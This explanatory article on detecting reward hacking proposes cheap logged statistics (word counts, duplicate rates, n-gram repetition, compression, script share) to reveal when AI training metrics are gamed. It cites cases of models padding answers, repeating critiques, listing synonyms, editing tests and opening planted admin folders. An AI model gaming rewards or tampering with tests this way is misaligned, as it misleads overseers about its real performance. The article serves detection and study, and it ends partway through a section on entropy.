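# Cheap statistics for detecting when an optimized metric is being gamed

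## What an optimized metric leaves unmeasured

An optimized metric is a number that training, selection or pay pushes upward, such as the reward in AI training, a website's click rate, or the sales count behind a bank clerk's bonus. Its designers choose it to stand for a goal that is usually too hard or too vague to measure directly. A gaming strategy is behaviour that raises the metric without serving that goal. When a trained AI system does this, it is usually called reward hacking. The metric can rise whether or not the goal is served, so a team can check for a particular gaming strategy by logging a tripwire, a second statistic that is easy to compute and changes when that strategy appears.

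A small training experiment gives a simple example of the problem. A researcher used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, an open language model with half a billion parameters (very small by current standards), on 100 school-level maths problems. The prompt asked for step-by-step working, with the final answer inside a pair of tags. The model wrote eight attempts at each problem, a short program gave each attempt a score (the reward), and the training algorithm made the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. In this run the program checked only for the tags, so an attempt that had them earned full reward whatever number was inside.

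| Training step | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts in the right format | 0.438 | 0.968 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Attempts with the right answer | 0.228 | 0.060 | 0.037 | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.025 |

The format score rose from 0.438 to 1.000 while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. The researcher logged accuracy throughout the run but kept it out of the reward, counting an attempt as correct if its last number matched the correct answer. By step 20 the reward was nearly perfect and accuracy had already dropped to about a quarter of its starting value, so anyone watching only the reward would have missed the drop. This was a single run with one random seed, so it doesn't show how often accuracy collapses like this or how far it usually falls.

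In a second run, the researcher rewarded correct answers and ignored the tags. Accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.335, and the share of attempts with tags fell from 0.390 to 0.062. In a third run, the researcher rewarded both, and both improved. Adding the missing quantity to the reward is therefore the obvious fix. It is a good one when the goal is easy to check, as with maths problems that come with an answer key, but most goals have no answer key.

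### Two strategies with the same score

If an honest strategy h and a gaming strategy g earn the same score M, no statistic computed from that score can separate them, because M(h) = M(g) implies f(M(h)) = f(M(g)) for every function f. This rules out averages, trend lines, outlier tests and classifiers trained on the history of scores. If scores vary between attempts, the same holds whenever both strategies produce the same distribution of scores. Telling the strategies apart requires a second measurement T, with T(h) different from T(g). Computer security calls this kind of source a side channel, meaning information about a system that comes from something other than its official output. For example, the time a chip takes to do a calculation can reveal part of a secret key.

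The argument depends on the scores being equal, and sometimes they are not. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) suggests treating a score far above expectation as a sign that an AI system is altering its reward directly. That can work for crude tampering, but it requires knowing how high an honest score could go, and optimization is meant to produce scores that nobody has seen before. In the maths example, a model with perfect formatting and perfect arithmetic would also have earned the final score of 1.000.

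### Why optimization finds the gap

An optimizer is anything that pushes the metric up, such as a training algorithm, a company that keeps the page designs with the most clicks, or employees trying to meet a target. Staff at the US bank Wells Fargo, for example, met sales targets by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. Gaming can arise without any intention to cheat, because an optimizer tries variations and keeps those that score well, and nothing in that process favors an honest variation over a gamed one with the same score. If the gaming strategy is also easier to learn, the optimizer tends to find it first. The small model mastered the tags within 20 steps, whereas its accuracy improved slowly and unevenly even in the run that rewarded accuracy.

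*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the point with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If its designers reward bleach consumption because good cleaning normally uses a lot of bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. The paper gives two reasons to expect more such gaming as systems grow. More complicated systems have more places for exploitable flaws, and an agent that has found an easy source of reward has no incentive to give it up.

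The bleach example is an instance of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse", and he gave the condition: "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is a later and broader paraphrase. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separated four mechanisms that the one phrase had covered:

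- Regressional: the metric equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the top scorers also means choosing the cases with the most favourable errors.
- Extremal: optimization pushes the system into a range where the old relation between metric and goal no longer holds, like a wind gauge past its design limit.
- Causal: somebody intervenes in a way that moves the metric and leaves the goal behind, like a teacher who changes the grades.
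- Adversarial: another party with different aims exploits the metric, like the people in a (possibly apocryphal) story from colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

A tripwire helps more with some of these than with others. Any inexact metric has regressional error. If the goal and the error are independent, normally distributed and have equal variance, a case that scores ten points above average on the metric will, on average, be only five points above average on the goal. No distinct behaviour causes the five-point gap, so a tripwire has nothing to detect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will be somewhat disappointing as players, even though nobody has gamed the metric.

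The causal kind leaves more detectable signs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how it could arise in a reward model, a model trained to predict how good a piece of text is. Suppose that informative answers tend to be both longer and better. The reward model may then learn to use length as a sign of quality, and selecting answers by its score will produce longer answers that are no better. A word count would detect this padding.

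The harm from over-optimizing a metric depends on the gap between the metric and the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguished a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the metric is merely useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. They proved that which form holds depends on the tail of the gap's distribution, and that damage is more likely when the tail is long. The main concern is therefore rare behaviours for which the metric is wrong by a very large amount, and a strong optimizer is good at finding them.

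### What happens to the attributes a metric omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which optimizing a metric that captures part of the goal fails to deliver that part or does harm elsewhere. In its model, the designer cares about L attributes of the world, but the metric includes only J of them (J < L). More of any attribute is better for the designer, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

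Their first theorem is that if optimization settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the optimizer could lower it a little, put the freed resources into an attribute that the metric includes, and raise the score. The state would therefore not be final.

The paper's example is a content feed with four attributes, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designer's utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is the hardest. The designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the metric. In the simulation, utility rises at first, levels off and then drops. If no attribute can go below zero, optimization ends with revenue and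 engagement quality at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a utility of about 14.1. Setting every attribute to 5 would give 20.

The loss in that example is moderate, but the second theorem gives conditions under which it has no limit. The main condition is that any sufficiently large change to the world is either infeasible or undesirable (formally, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set, for every level u). Diminishing returns on each attribute and some technical assumptions guarantee this. Then, if the omitted attribute can fall far enough, fully optimizing a metric that omits it pushes the designer's utility below any given level, whichever optimization algorithm is used.

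The theorem assumes that optimization is carried to its end, whereas real training runs stop. It also assumes that the attributes compete for the same resources. If the optimizer can leave the omitted attributes exactly as they were, gains in a suitably built metric are real gains. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a local result: if the metric covers the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use, and the optimizer wastes nothing, then improvements close to the starting point are genuine. Early success is therefore weak evidence about later success, because the model predicts it whether or not further optimization does harm. To detect when improvements stop being genuine, a designer has to measure something the metric omits.

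Making the metric more accurate does not necessarily reduce the harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which the metric's only error is that it gives a small reward for a means to the goal as well as rewarding the goal itself. Reaching the goal brings a large reward followed by a long stretch with none. Staying at the means brings a small reward continually, which gives a higher average over the long run, so a policy that maximizes the metric stays there.

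### Metrics that nobody can game

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines whether an imperfect metric can still be safe to optimize. It compares policies, which are rules (possibly with some randomness) for what to do in each situation. A metric and a true reward are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the metric while lowering the true reward. Otherwise, they are unhackable.

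Their example is another cleaning robot, in a house where the attic, bedroom and kitchen matter equally. A metric that counts only the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but unhackable, because no set of cleaned rooms scores higher than another while being worse for the owner. A metric that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Omitting one more room therefore makes the metric hackable, and in a realistic task nobody can list everything that matters.

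For the general case, they proved that safe simplifications essentially do not exist. If the set of policies includes all randomized ones, any unhackable pair of rewards must either rank all policies identically or include a constant reward, which leaves nothing to optimize. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each non-constant reward increases fastest in one fixed direction in the space of these frequencies. Unless two rewards share that direction, some change in policy raises one and lowers the other, and randomized policies allow small changes in every direction. The result also holds for policies that already score close to the maximum, because there is still room for such changes among them.

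For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that an imperfect but unhackable metric always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small condition missing from that result, which is that the policies' patterns of behaviour must not all lie on one line. The result offers limited reassurance about neural networks, because training adjusts their behaviour almost continuously.

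Under the definition used in these theorems, any reversal makes a metric hackable, however slight it is and however unlikely the optimizer is to encounter it. Skalse and colleagues call this definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable metric does not have to lead to hacking. They cite earlier experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing a deliberately imperfect reward produced hacking in five of nine settings. Laidlaw and colleagues have since proposed a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It applies to a metric that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy, and counts that metric as hackable only if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to what an engineer wants to know, which is whether the optimized system is worse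 than the one it replaced.

Even on the looser definition, someone has to compare the new system with the old one on something other than the metric. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as routine practice and recommends logging real task metrics separately from the training reward. In one of its examples, a drone rewarded for providing network coverage learns to hover near users while its battery level, which the drone already measures, runs dangerously low.

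### The tripwire

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, contains an early use of the term "trip wire" in machine learning. The paper proposes that designers plant a few plausible vulnerabilities that a well-behaved agent would leave alone, monitor them, and stop the agent if it exploits one. It presents trip wires as a diagnostic aid and not as a solution, since a sufficiently capable agent might recognize the trap and avoid it.

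A tripwire for an optimized metric is an easily computed statistic, outside the metric, that a team logs to reveal one named gaming strategy. The designers add only this measurement and rely on the metric's existing flaws instead of planting a vulnerability as bait. The unexpectedly high score in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* is a similar tripwire, but it is based on the metric itself, so it cannot catch a gaming strategy that scores no better than honest work.

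The statistic should need little compute, so that the team can calculate it for every rollout (one complete attempt at a task) instead of a small sample. It should also be deterministic, meaning that, like a word count, it gives the same value every time on the same input and involves no model's judgement. The verdicts of an LLM judge, a language model asked to decide whether an attempt is legitimate, can shift with its instructions or version, so a change in the log may reflect the judge and not the system under study. The statistic also needs a baseline, the range of values it takes when the system is known to behave as intended, because a raw number is hard to interpret without one.

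Unlike the accuracy log in the maths experiment, a tripwire does not measure the intended goal. The accuracy log required the correct answer to every problem. Without an answer key, the researcher could still have guessed that a model optimized to produce tags might skip the working and put tags around a guess. They could then have logged the number of words before the opening tag. A sharp fall in that number would have been a reason to read some attempts. A steady number would have ruled out very little, since the model could have written just as much working and still got it wrong.

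## Naming the gaming strategy and choosing a statistic for it

A tripwire reveals one particular gaming strategy, so a team has to name the strategy before it can choose the statistic. In the maths experiment, the idea of counting the words before the opening tag came from reading the scoring rule and asking how a model could satisfy it without solving the problem. The same reasoning works for other metrics, in six steps:

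1. Write down what the metric counts. This should be the scoring rule as the program applies it, not the goal behind it. In the maths experiment, the program counted answers that had a pair of tags.
2. List what the metric leaves out, such as correctness, length, cost, repetition, or anything that happens after the moment of measurement.
3. Ask for the cheapest way to raise the metric with no real work. An optimizer tends to find easy strategies first, so an easy one deserves a tripwire before an ingenious one.
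4. Predict what that strategy must change in the logs. A change that the strategy cannot avoid is more useful than one that merely tends to accompany it.
5. Pick a statistic that measures the change, and keep it out of the metric.
6. Record the statistic's baseline before optimization starts, on the same kinds of task, including how much it varies from case to case.

The baseline has to be measured early because later outputs may already contain gaming. An AI developer who forgot this step can often run a saved copy of the original model. But a hospital or shop that introduced a bonus last year has only the records it kept from before the change.

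### Critiques rewarded for recall

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to act as critics. A critic reads a question and two answers, critiques both answers, and picks the better one. Developers usually base the reward only on whether the pick is correct. But with only two options, a critic can often pick correctly for bad reasons. When the team tested existing models, about 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct picks and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with flawed critiques.

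The team therefore added a second reward for critiques that resembled a human's critiques of the same answers. Another language model extracted the separate points from both texts and compared them. At first the team scored the comparison by recall, the share of the human's points that also appeared in the critic's text.

The six steps would have exposed a weakness in this reward. It counts how many of the human's points the critic matched, but not how many other points the critic made. If the human made two points, a critic that makes only those two gets a recall of 1, and so does a critic that makes those two plus eighteen others. An extra critique can raise recall but never lower it. The easiest strategy is therefore to write more critiques, including stock ones that would suit almost any answer. This must increase the number of separate critiques per response, so that number is the statistic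 to log, with its range before training as the baseline.

The critic did learn this strategy. It wrote an excessive number of critiques, its training reward rose, and its performance on separate benchmarks fell.

A conventional check of the reward had not revealed that it could be gamed. The team had labelled 49 critiques as correct or incorrect and tested how well different scoring methods reproduced the labels. Recall did at least as well as F1, the main alternative, with each of the three language models used for scoring, and it also achieved the highest accuracy, 94%. A metric can agree well with human labels on existing outputs and still be easy to game, because a fixed sample may contain few or no outputs that exploit the metric's weakness.

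The team then switched to F1. This combines recall (R) with precision (P), the share of the critic's points that match one of the human's:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A critic that makes twenty points and matches both of the human's now has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.1, which gives an F1 of about 0.18. The team gave the reward only when F1 was above 0.5, so the old strategy no longer worked. Because human critiques are expensive, the team also trained another model to predict this reward for examples without them.

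Late in a long training run, the critic began using a different strategy, writing the same critique again and again. Responses became extremely long, the reward for critiques rose implausibly, and the critic's picks became less accurate.

Repetition could pay under F1 in more than one way. If the comparison merges repeated points, a repeat costs nothing in precision. If it counts each copy as a separate match, a repeat raises precision. A critic with one correct point and three wrong ones has a precision of 1/4, but with ten copies of the correct point its precision is 10/13. In both cases the strategy leaves duplicates in the text, so the statistic to log is the duplicate rate:

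duplicate rate = 1 − (distinct items / all items)

A short program can measure repetition by converting a response to lowercase, splitting it into sentences, removing punctuation, and counting exact repeats. Wang and colleagues responded by telling the model that compares responses to look for repeated arguments first. This makes the check part of the reward, which changes what the optimizer can gain by evading the check.

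### A model that listed synonyms

Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, had a similar problem with a model that names the emotions of the person in a video clip. The model can use any words, so the scoring program has to accept "joyful" where a human annotator wrote "happy". The program reduces each word to a base form, replaces synonyms with a single word, and then uses an emotion wheel, a chart that sorts specific emotions under broader ones, to replace each emotion with its broader group. It removes duplicates, computes F1 between the model's groups and the annotator's, and averages the result over five wheels.

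Two words in the same group therefore count as one, so the model loses no precision by listing both. An additional word may match something the earlier words missed. During training, the model began to list many redundant emotion words, which made its answers slower to generate and harder to read.

Four hypothetical outputs show how item count and duplicate rate respond to these strategies:

| Output | Items | Duplicate rate (exact repeats) |
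|---|---|---|
| An honest critic makes 3 points | 3 | 0 |
| A critic trained on recall makes 20 different points | 20 | 0 |
| A critic makes 1 point three times | 3 | 0.67 |
| An emotion model lists 8 words for 2 emotions | 8 | 0 |

Item count detects the critic trained on recall, but the duplicate rate does not. Only the duplicate rate detects the critic that repeats itself, since three items is a normal number. In the actual training run, the repeated critiques also made responses very long, so a raw item count would probably have risen too. But it would not have shown whether the critic was making many different points or repeating one, which the team would need to know to repair the reward.

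Item count also catches synonyms, which a count of exact repeats misses because "happy" and "joyful" are different words. The team could fix this by computing the duplicate rate after the scoring program has grouped the words. Eight words in two groups would then give a rate of 0.75. Lian and colleagues used a language model to build the lists of word forms and synonyms, but the statistic is still deterministic because looking up a word in the finished lists always gives the same group.

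### Finding strategies before training starts

In both cases the researchers discovered the strategy after a model had learned it. A team that wants its baseline in place before training has to find strategies earlier, and the easiest way is to consult a catalogue. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends one by Krakovna and colleagues (2020), which documents dozens of real cases from robotics, simulation and reinforcement learning. For programming agents, *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) divides known exploits into 54 kinds. These range from blatant ones, such as editing the tests a program is supposed to pass, to ones closer to bad style, such as flooding the code with comments.

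Catalogues use different names for the same behaviour. *RH-Detect* (2026) maps the labels of several datasets onto one set of categories, which include style, evaluation, environment, tampering and deception. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) also lists signs of each kind of gaming beside its description. For direct tampering with the reward, the signs are sudden jumps and impossible scores. The paper flags any score more than three interquartile ranges above the third quartile or below the first (the interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the data). This check misses gaming that earns an ordinary score, as does any check on the metric alone.

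A catalogue contains only gaming strategies that somebody has already noticed. The synonym strategy depended on how one scoring program grouped words, so a team could easily have read a general catalogue without thinking of it.

Engineers have a more systematic method called failure mode and effects analysis. As *Automated Computation of Therapies Using Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2024) describes it, the analyst divides a system into components and functions and identifies the possible failures of each function. A team can analyze a scoring program the same way. For example, the reward for critiques extracts points from a text, matches them to a human's points, and combines the matches into a score. The extraction might count one point twice, the matching might accept a vague remark as equivalent to a specific one, and the combination might ignore surplus points. Each failure that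 raises the score is a candidate gaming strategy, and this list includes both strategies that Wang and colleagues encountered.

The analyst then rates each failure for occurrence, severity and lack of detectability. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) gives scales for using the method on medical machine learning. Occurrence runs from below 0.01% of cases to above 5%, and lack of detectability runs from a chance below 1 in 10,000 that the failure goes unnoticed to a chance above 1 in 5. Engineers commonly multiply the three ratings to decide which failures to deal with first. A tripwire improves only the detectability rating.

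When an optimizer is involved, a team should base a gaming strategy's occurrence rating on how much the strategy would raise the metric and how easily the optimizer could reach it, not on how often it appears at the start. Past failures are a reasonable guide to future ones for a machine part, but training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A strategy that appears in one output in 10,000 before training may appear in most outputs afterwards. The method also relies on expert judgement and takes a long time for complex processes. It works best with people from several professions, which is a reason to include somebody who did not design the metric.

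### Paired probes

Failure analysis requires a scoring rule that people can read, and a reward model doesn't have one because its scores come from a neural network. A team can still learn what raises the scores by testing the model with paired probes, which are two texts that differ in only one feature. If the model consistently scores the longer of two equivalent answers higher, padding is a likely gaming strategy and word count is a suitable tripwire.

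*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) is a software library that includes such a test for length, confident tone, formatting, flattery and repetition. For length, the altered answer has the same content as the neutral one but is three to four times as long. The library subtracts the neutral answer's reward from the altered answer's reward for each pair. It then reports the mean of these differences divided by their standard deviation, under the name Cohen's d. A positive value means the reward model favours the altered version on average.

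Nadaf tested two open reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Skywork penalized a confident tone (d = −2.08) and markdown formatting (−0.95), while ArmoRM rewarded both (+2.40 and +0.91). Both strongly penalized flattery. If these results held up, a team training against ArmoRM would need a tripwire for formatting, and a team using Skywork might not. However, each feature was tested with two pairs, except length with three and repetition with one. The repetition pair gave an infinite d because a single difference has no spread to divide by. Nadaf describes the built-in probes as diagnostic, not statistical, and advises at least 30 pairs per feature.

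Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran a larger study with 100 questions for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite each answer with more of one feature and then rewrite it back, so that both versions showed the effects of rewriting. They showed the pairs to four reward models and to three general-purpose language models used as evaluators, and collected three human judgements on each pair.

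The reward models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, their strongest apparent bias in the study, but people liked the lists too. The models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of those pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. A rise in list formatting during training could therefore reflect what people want, whereas a rise in jargon is better evidence of gaming. For their analysis of the training data, Bharadwaj and colleagues also defined an automatic measure of each feature, such as a count of tokens (words or parts of words) for length and a yes-or-no check for lists. A team could log the same measures as tripwires.

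Probes also show whether to watch for longer or shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) used maths questions because a correct answer can be a single number or several hundred words. An older reward model scored the long version higher, while some newer ones overcorrected and penalized it. A team that watches only for longer answers would miss a model that learns to leave out useful explanation.

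Correcting one bias can make another more important. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) examines reward models that rely on several superficial features at once. If developers correct for length, optimization pressure moves to the remaining features, most likely flattery and expressed confidence, according to the paper. The critics that Wang and colleagues trained similarly shifted from many critiques to repeated ones. After any change to the reward, a team should therefore repeat the six steps and keep the old tripwires running.

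### Comparing candidate statistics

Several statistics may respond to the same strategy. A critic that writes too many critiques also writes more words and takes longer to finish. Three quantities help a team choose among the candidates, starting with separation:

d = (gaming mean − honest mean) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is the typical spread within each group. Suppose honest critics make 4 points on average and gaming critics make 12, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. Item count then has a separation of 4. If honest responses average 200 words and gaming ones 400, with a standard deviation of 100 in both groups, word count has a separation of 2. Item count is the better choice because gaming triples the number of points but only doubles the number of words, while honest responses vary equally in both relative to their averages. To estimate the gaming mean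 before training, the team can produce examples of gaming, for instance by telling a model to write as many critiques as possible.

This formula compares two separate groups of outputs, whereas Nadaf's version divides by the standard deviation of differences within pairs. Paired texts share a topic and most of their wording, so the differences can be very consistent even when they are small. A large paired d therefore means that a reward model reliably rewards a feature, but that feature may not separate gaming from honest outputs.

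Separation describes groups, but a team usually has to decide about a single output or a single training run. The likelihood ratio is more useful for that:

likelihood ratio = P(observed value | gaming) / P(observed value | honest)

If 90% of gaming critics make more than eight points and 3% of honest ones do, a response with more than eight points has a likelihood ratio of 30, meaning it multiplies the prior odds of gaming by 30. If gaming is rare, the resulting odds can still be low, so alarm levels depend on base rates as well as on the statistic.

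When both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, a value at the gaming mean has a likelihood ratio of e^(d²/2), where d is the separation. The ratio is about 1.6 for a separation of 1, 7.4 for 2, and nearly 3,000 for 4, so a modest gain in separation raises it substantially. The largest figures are too high for most real statistics, because honest behaviour produces extreme values, such as an answer with a dozen real faults, more often than a normal distribution predicts.

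The likelihood ratio also works for yes-or-no checks, such as whether an agent changed a test file. If no honest agent in the baseline did so, the honest group has no spread, and separation can be infinite or meaningless. The team can still estimate how often an honest agent might do it, but should assume a small probability instead of zero.

The third quantity, evasion cost, measures how closely the statistic is tied to what makes the strategy pay. Its formula is this text's own and not a standard one:

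evasion cost = (best gaming score) − (best gaming score with the statistic held in its baseline range)

Suppose a critic rewarded for recall writes stock critiques without reading the answers. It has 20 of them, and the human's points are always among them, each equally likely. Writing all 20 gives a recall of 1. If the critic may write only 4, the top of the baseline range, its expected recall is 4/20, or 0.2, so item count has an evasion cost of 0.8. The average length of a critique has an evasion cost of zero, because the critic can write 20 critiques of normal length and still get full recall. Average length might separate the two groups well for a while if the stock critiques happened to be short, but the strategy doesn't require them to be short.

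An experiment by Lian and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how many points their emotion model would lose if it gamed the metric without producing overlong lists. They penalized these lists by multiplying the reward by a factor that shrank as the model's list grew longer than the annotator's. One version halved the reward for a list twice as long as the annotator's. All three versions eliminated the overlong lists. The model scored 68.39 without a penalty, 68.05 with the loosest penalty and 67.60 with the strictest. If 68.05 is the best any model can do with lists of normal length, a gaming model would lose at least 0.34 points by keeping its lists to that length, which is about the size of the random variation between their training runs.

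The extra words had therefore gained the model very little, so removing them lost it little. For the same reason, item count might not remain informative under optimization pressure, because a model could keep its lists short and lose almost nothing. How hard a statistic is to evade matters most if it later becomes part of the reward or if people start to select models by it. Otherwise, separation and the likelihood ratio are better guides.

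### What cheapness and determinism provide

A statistic that takes little compute can cover every rollout. If a gaming strategy appears in one rollout in 1,000, a reviewer who reads 100 random rollouts has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. A program that counts duplicates in all 100,000 rollouts of a training run will process about 100 examples of it, and can list the most extreme ones first for the reviewer.

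A deterministic statistic is also reproducible. A team that thinks of a new statistic in June can compute it on January's logs and compare the results directly with June's. With an LLM judge, changing the model can invalidate that comparison. When Wang and colleagues also asked language models directly whether each of the 49 critiques in the test was correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the human labels 73% of the time, GPT-5 mini 49%, and GPT-4o mini 27%.

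An LLM judge can also share the weaknesses of the metric it is supposed to check. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, LLM evaluators preferred the flattering version of an answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. If a model learns to flatter because its reward model scores flattery highly, an LLM judge may score it highly too. Counting agreeing phrases avoids this bias, although it will miss flattery that uses other words.

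LLM judges have the advantage that they can detect a strategy nobody described to them in advance. Deshpande and colleagues tested this on 517 records of programming sessions, about half of which contained an exploit. They scored judges by macro F1, which averages performance on sessions with and without exploits. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when given one session at a time and 63% when it could compare several. These results are for models available in January 2026, and later models may do better.

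A deterministic check lacks that flexibility. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) embeds known exploits in test tasks so that a program can establish whether an agent used them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies this method to 89 command-line tasks, where programs detect access to an admin folder. One script converted all 89 tasks, which would have been impractical if each had needed its own detector. Every flag corresponds to a real access. However, an agent that cheats without touching the folder is counted as honest, so the paper describes its checks as "sound but not complete" and its rates as a lower bound on reward hacking.

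Statistics such as item count are less direct than checking whether a planted folder was opened, which is itself the behaviour of interest. A long list of critiques is only a sign of gaming, since it may also come from an answer with many faults, and the program counts both the same way. Determinism doesn't fix this, nor does it prevent mistakes in the program. If the program splits sentences wrongly, it will produce the same wrong duplicate rate every time.

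For each tripwire, a team should therefore list the honest behaviours that could also move it. Whoever investigates an alarm can then check those first, and if the list is long, the team should look for another statistic. The table below lists honest causes for ten metrics. Its first three rows come from the training runs described above, although the statistics are proposals. The row on tags comes from the maths experiment. *AffectGPT-R1* (2026), an earlier version of the emotion paper, similarly found that rewarding the model only for the correct format lowered its emotion score from 62.52 to 59.22.

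| Optimized metric | Gaming strategy | Statistic to log | Honest behaviour that also moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a human's critiques that a critic matches | Write as many critiques as possible | Distinct critiques per response | Reviewing an answer with many real faults |
| F1 match with a human's critiques | Repeat the same critique | Duplicate rate | Restating the main point in a conclusion |
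| Emotion match after merging synonyms | List many words for one emotion | Words per emotion group | Describing shades of a complex feeling |
| Reward model that favours long answers | Pad the answer | Word count | Answering harder questions |
| Reward model that favours jargon | Replace plain words with technical ones | Share of words missing from a list of common words | Answering a specialist's question |
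| Answers with the required tags | Put tags around a guess | Words before the opening tag | Solving an easy problem that needs little working |
| Share of software tests passed | Edit the tests | Number of test files changed | Correcting a faulty test |
| Speed of a program | Skip the computation | Running time compared with the hardware's speed limit | Finding a method that needs less computation |
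| Click rate of a headline | Promise something the page lacks | Share of readers who leave within seconds | Answering the reader's question in the first line |
| Accounts opened per bank employee | Open accounts nobody asked for | Share of new accounts with no activity | Opening an account for a customer who plans to use it later |

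## Statistics on the text that language models produce

A language model outputs text, so many tripwires for it need only the saved responses and a short program. The example below has three made-up sentences. The last ends in дом, the Russian word for house, to imitate a stray word that training might introduce into an English story.

> The rain fell on the roof. The rain fell on the road. The rain fell on the дом.

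### Length

The simplest statistic is the number of words or tokens in a response. The sample has 18 words. Teams usually log the average over a batch and compare it with the average before training:

length ratio = mean length now / mean length before training

A ratio well above 1 suggests padding, and one well below 1 suggests that the model is leaving out useful content. The ratio can also change for legitimate reasons, such as users starting to ask for more detail, so both averages should come from the same prompts.

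The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the exploitation of writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking. It cites experiments by Singhal and colleagues in which responses grew longer throughout training and much of the measured improvement came from length. It also describes a newer kind of padding in models trained to reason. If the reward favours many dense logical steps, a model may repeat thoughts or go through pointless rounds of self-correction. A word count detects the added length, but it can't distinguish padding from the extra reasoning that a hard problem needs.

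Average length can also hide changes, so von Csefalvay (2025), in *The post-training instrument cluster*, recommends logging the spread of lengths and the share of responses cut off at the length limit. If the spread shrinks while the average stays the same, the model may be settling on a single template. If many responses reach the limit, the average understates how much the model would have written without it. As a rule of thumb, he suggests investigating when the average shifts by more than 30% or the variance by more than 50%.

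### Repetition and compression

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The share of n-grams that repeat an earlier one is:

repeated n-gram rate = 1 − (distinct n-grams / all n-grams)

Without capitals and punctuation, the sample contains 16 three-word runs. "The rain fell", "rain fell on" and "fell on the" each occur three times, so six of the 16 are repeats and 10 are distinct. The rate is 1 − 10/16, or 0.375. A duplicate rate based on whole sentences would be zero, because no two sentences are identical. The n-gram rate therefore detects repetition with small changes, which a model may produce if a judge rewards more text and overlooks the repetition. Some repetition is legitimate, such as a phrase that a poet repeats deliberately or the defined terms in a contract. Longer texts also repeat more n-grams, so a fair comparison uses passages of equal length.

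Compression gives a similar measure without a choice of n:

compression ratio = size of the text / size after compression

Compression programs such as gzip replace a repeated string with a short pointer to the earlier copy. In the sample, most of the second and third sentences could become pointers to the first. A high ratio can therefore indicate repeated wording, layout or punctuation, but legitimate tables, lists and computer code also compress well. Very short texts compress badly because the compressed file has a fixed overhead.

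A team can also compress many responses together. If a model answers different questions with the same template, the ratio for the batch rises even though no single response repeats itself. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models working with both images and text that learned templates that earned a high reward whatever the input was. On questions about charts, a reward based only on format grew by a factor of 4.7 during training, while accuracy grew by a factor of 1.1. Batch compression could have flagged the template without an answer key, but a team would still need the accuracy figures to see how little the model had learned.

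### Letters from an unexpected script

The Unicode standard, which assigns a number to each character that computers display, also records which script a letter belongs to. A program can look up every letter in a response and compute:

script share = letters outside the expected script / all letters

Three of the sample's 59 letters are Cyrillic, so its script share is 3/59, or about 5%. The share is normally close to zero in an English task. A rise can mean that a model has drifted into text that still satisfies an automated judge but that a person would find broken. Translations, foreign names and the Greek letters in mathematics also raise the share, for legitimate reasons. The statistic misses a French word in an English sentence because both languages use the Latin script. Stray symbols need a separate count.

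### Entropy

Entropy measures how varied a model's choices are. At each step, a language model assigns a probability p to every token that could come next, and the entropy of that choice is:

H = −Σ p log p

If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, the entropy is 1 bit. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. Developers average the entropy over all the tokens in a batch and track it during training.

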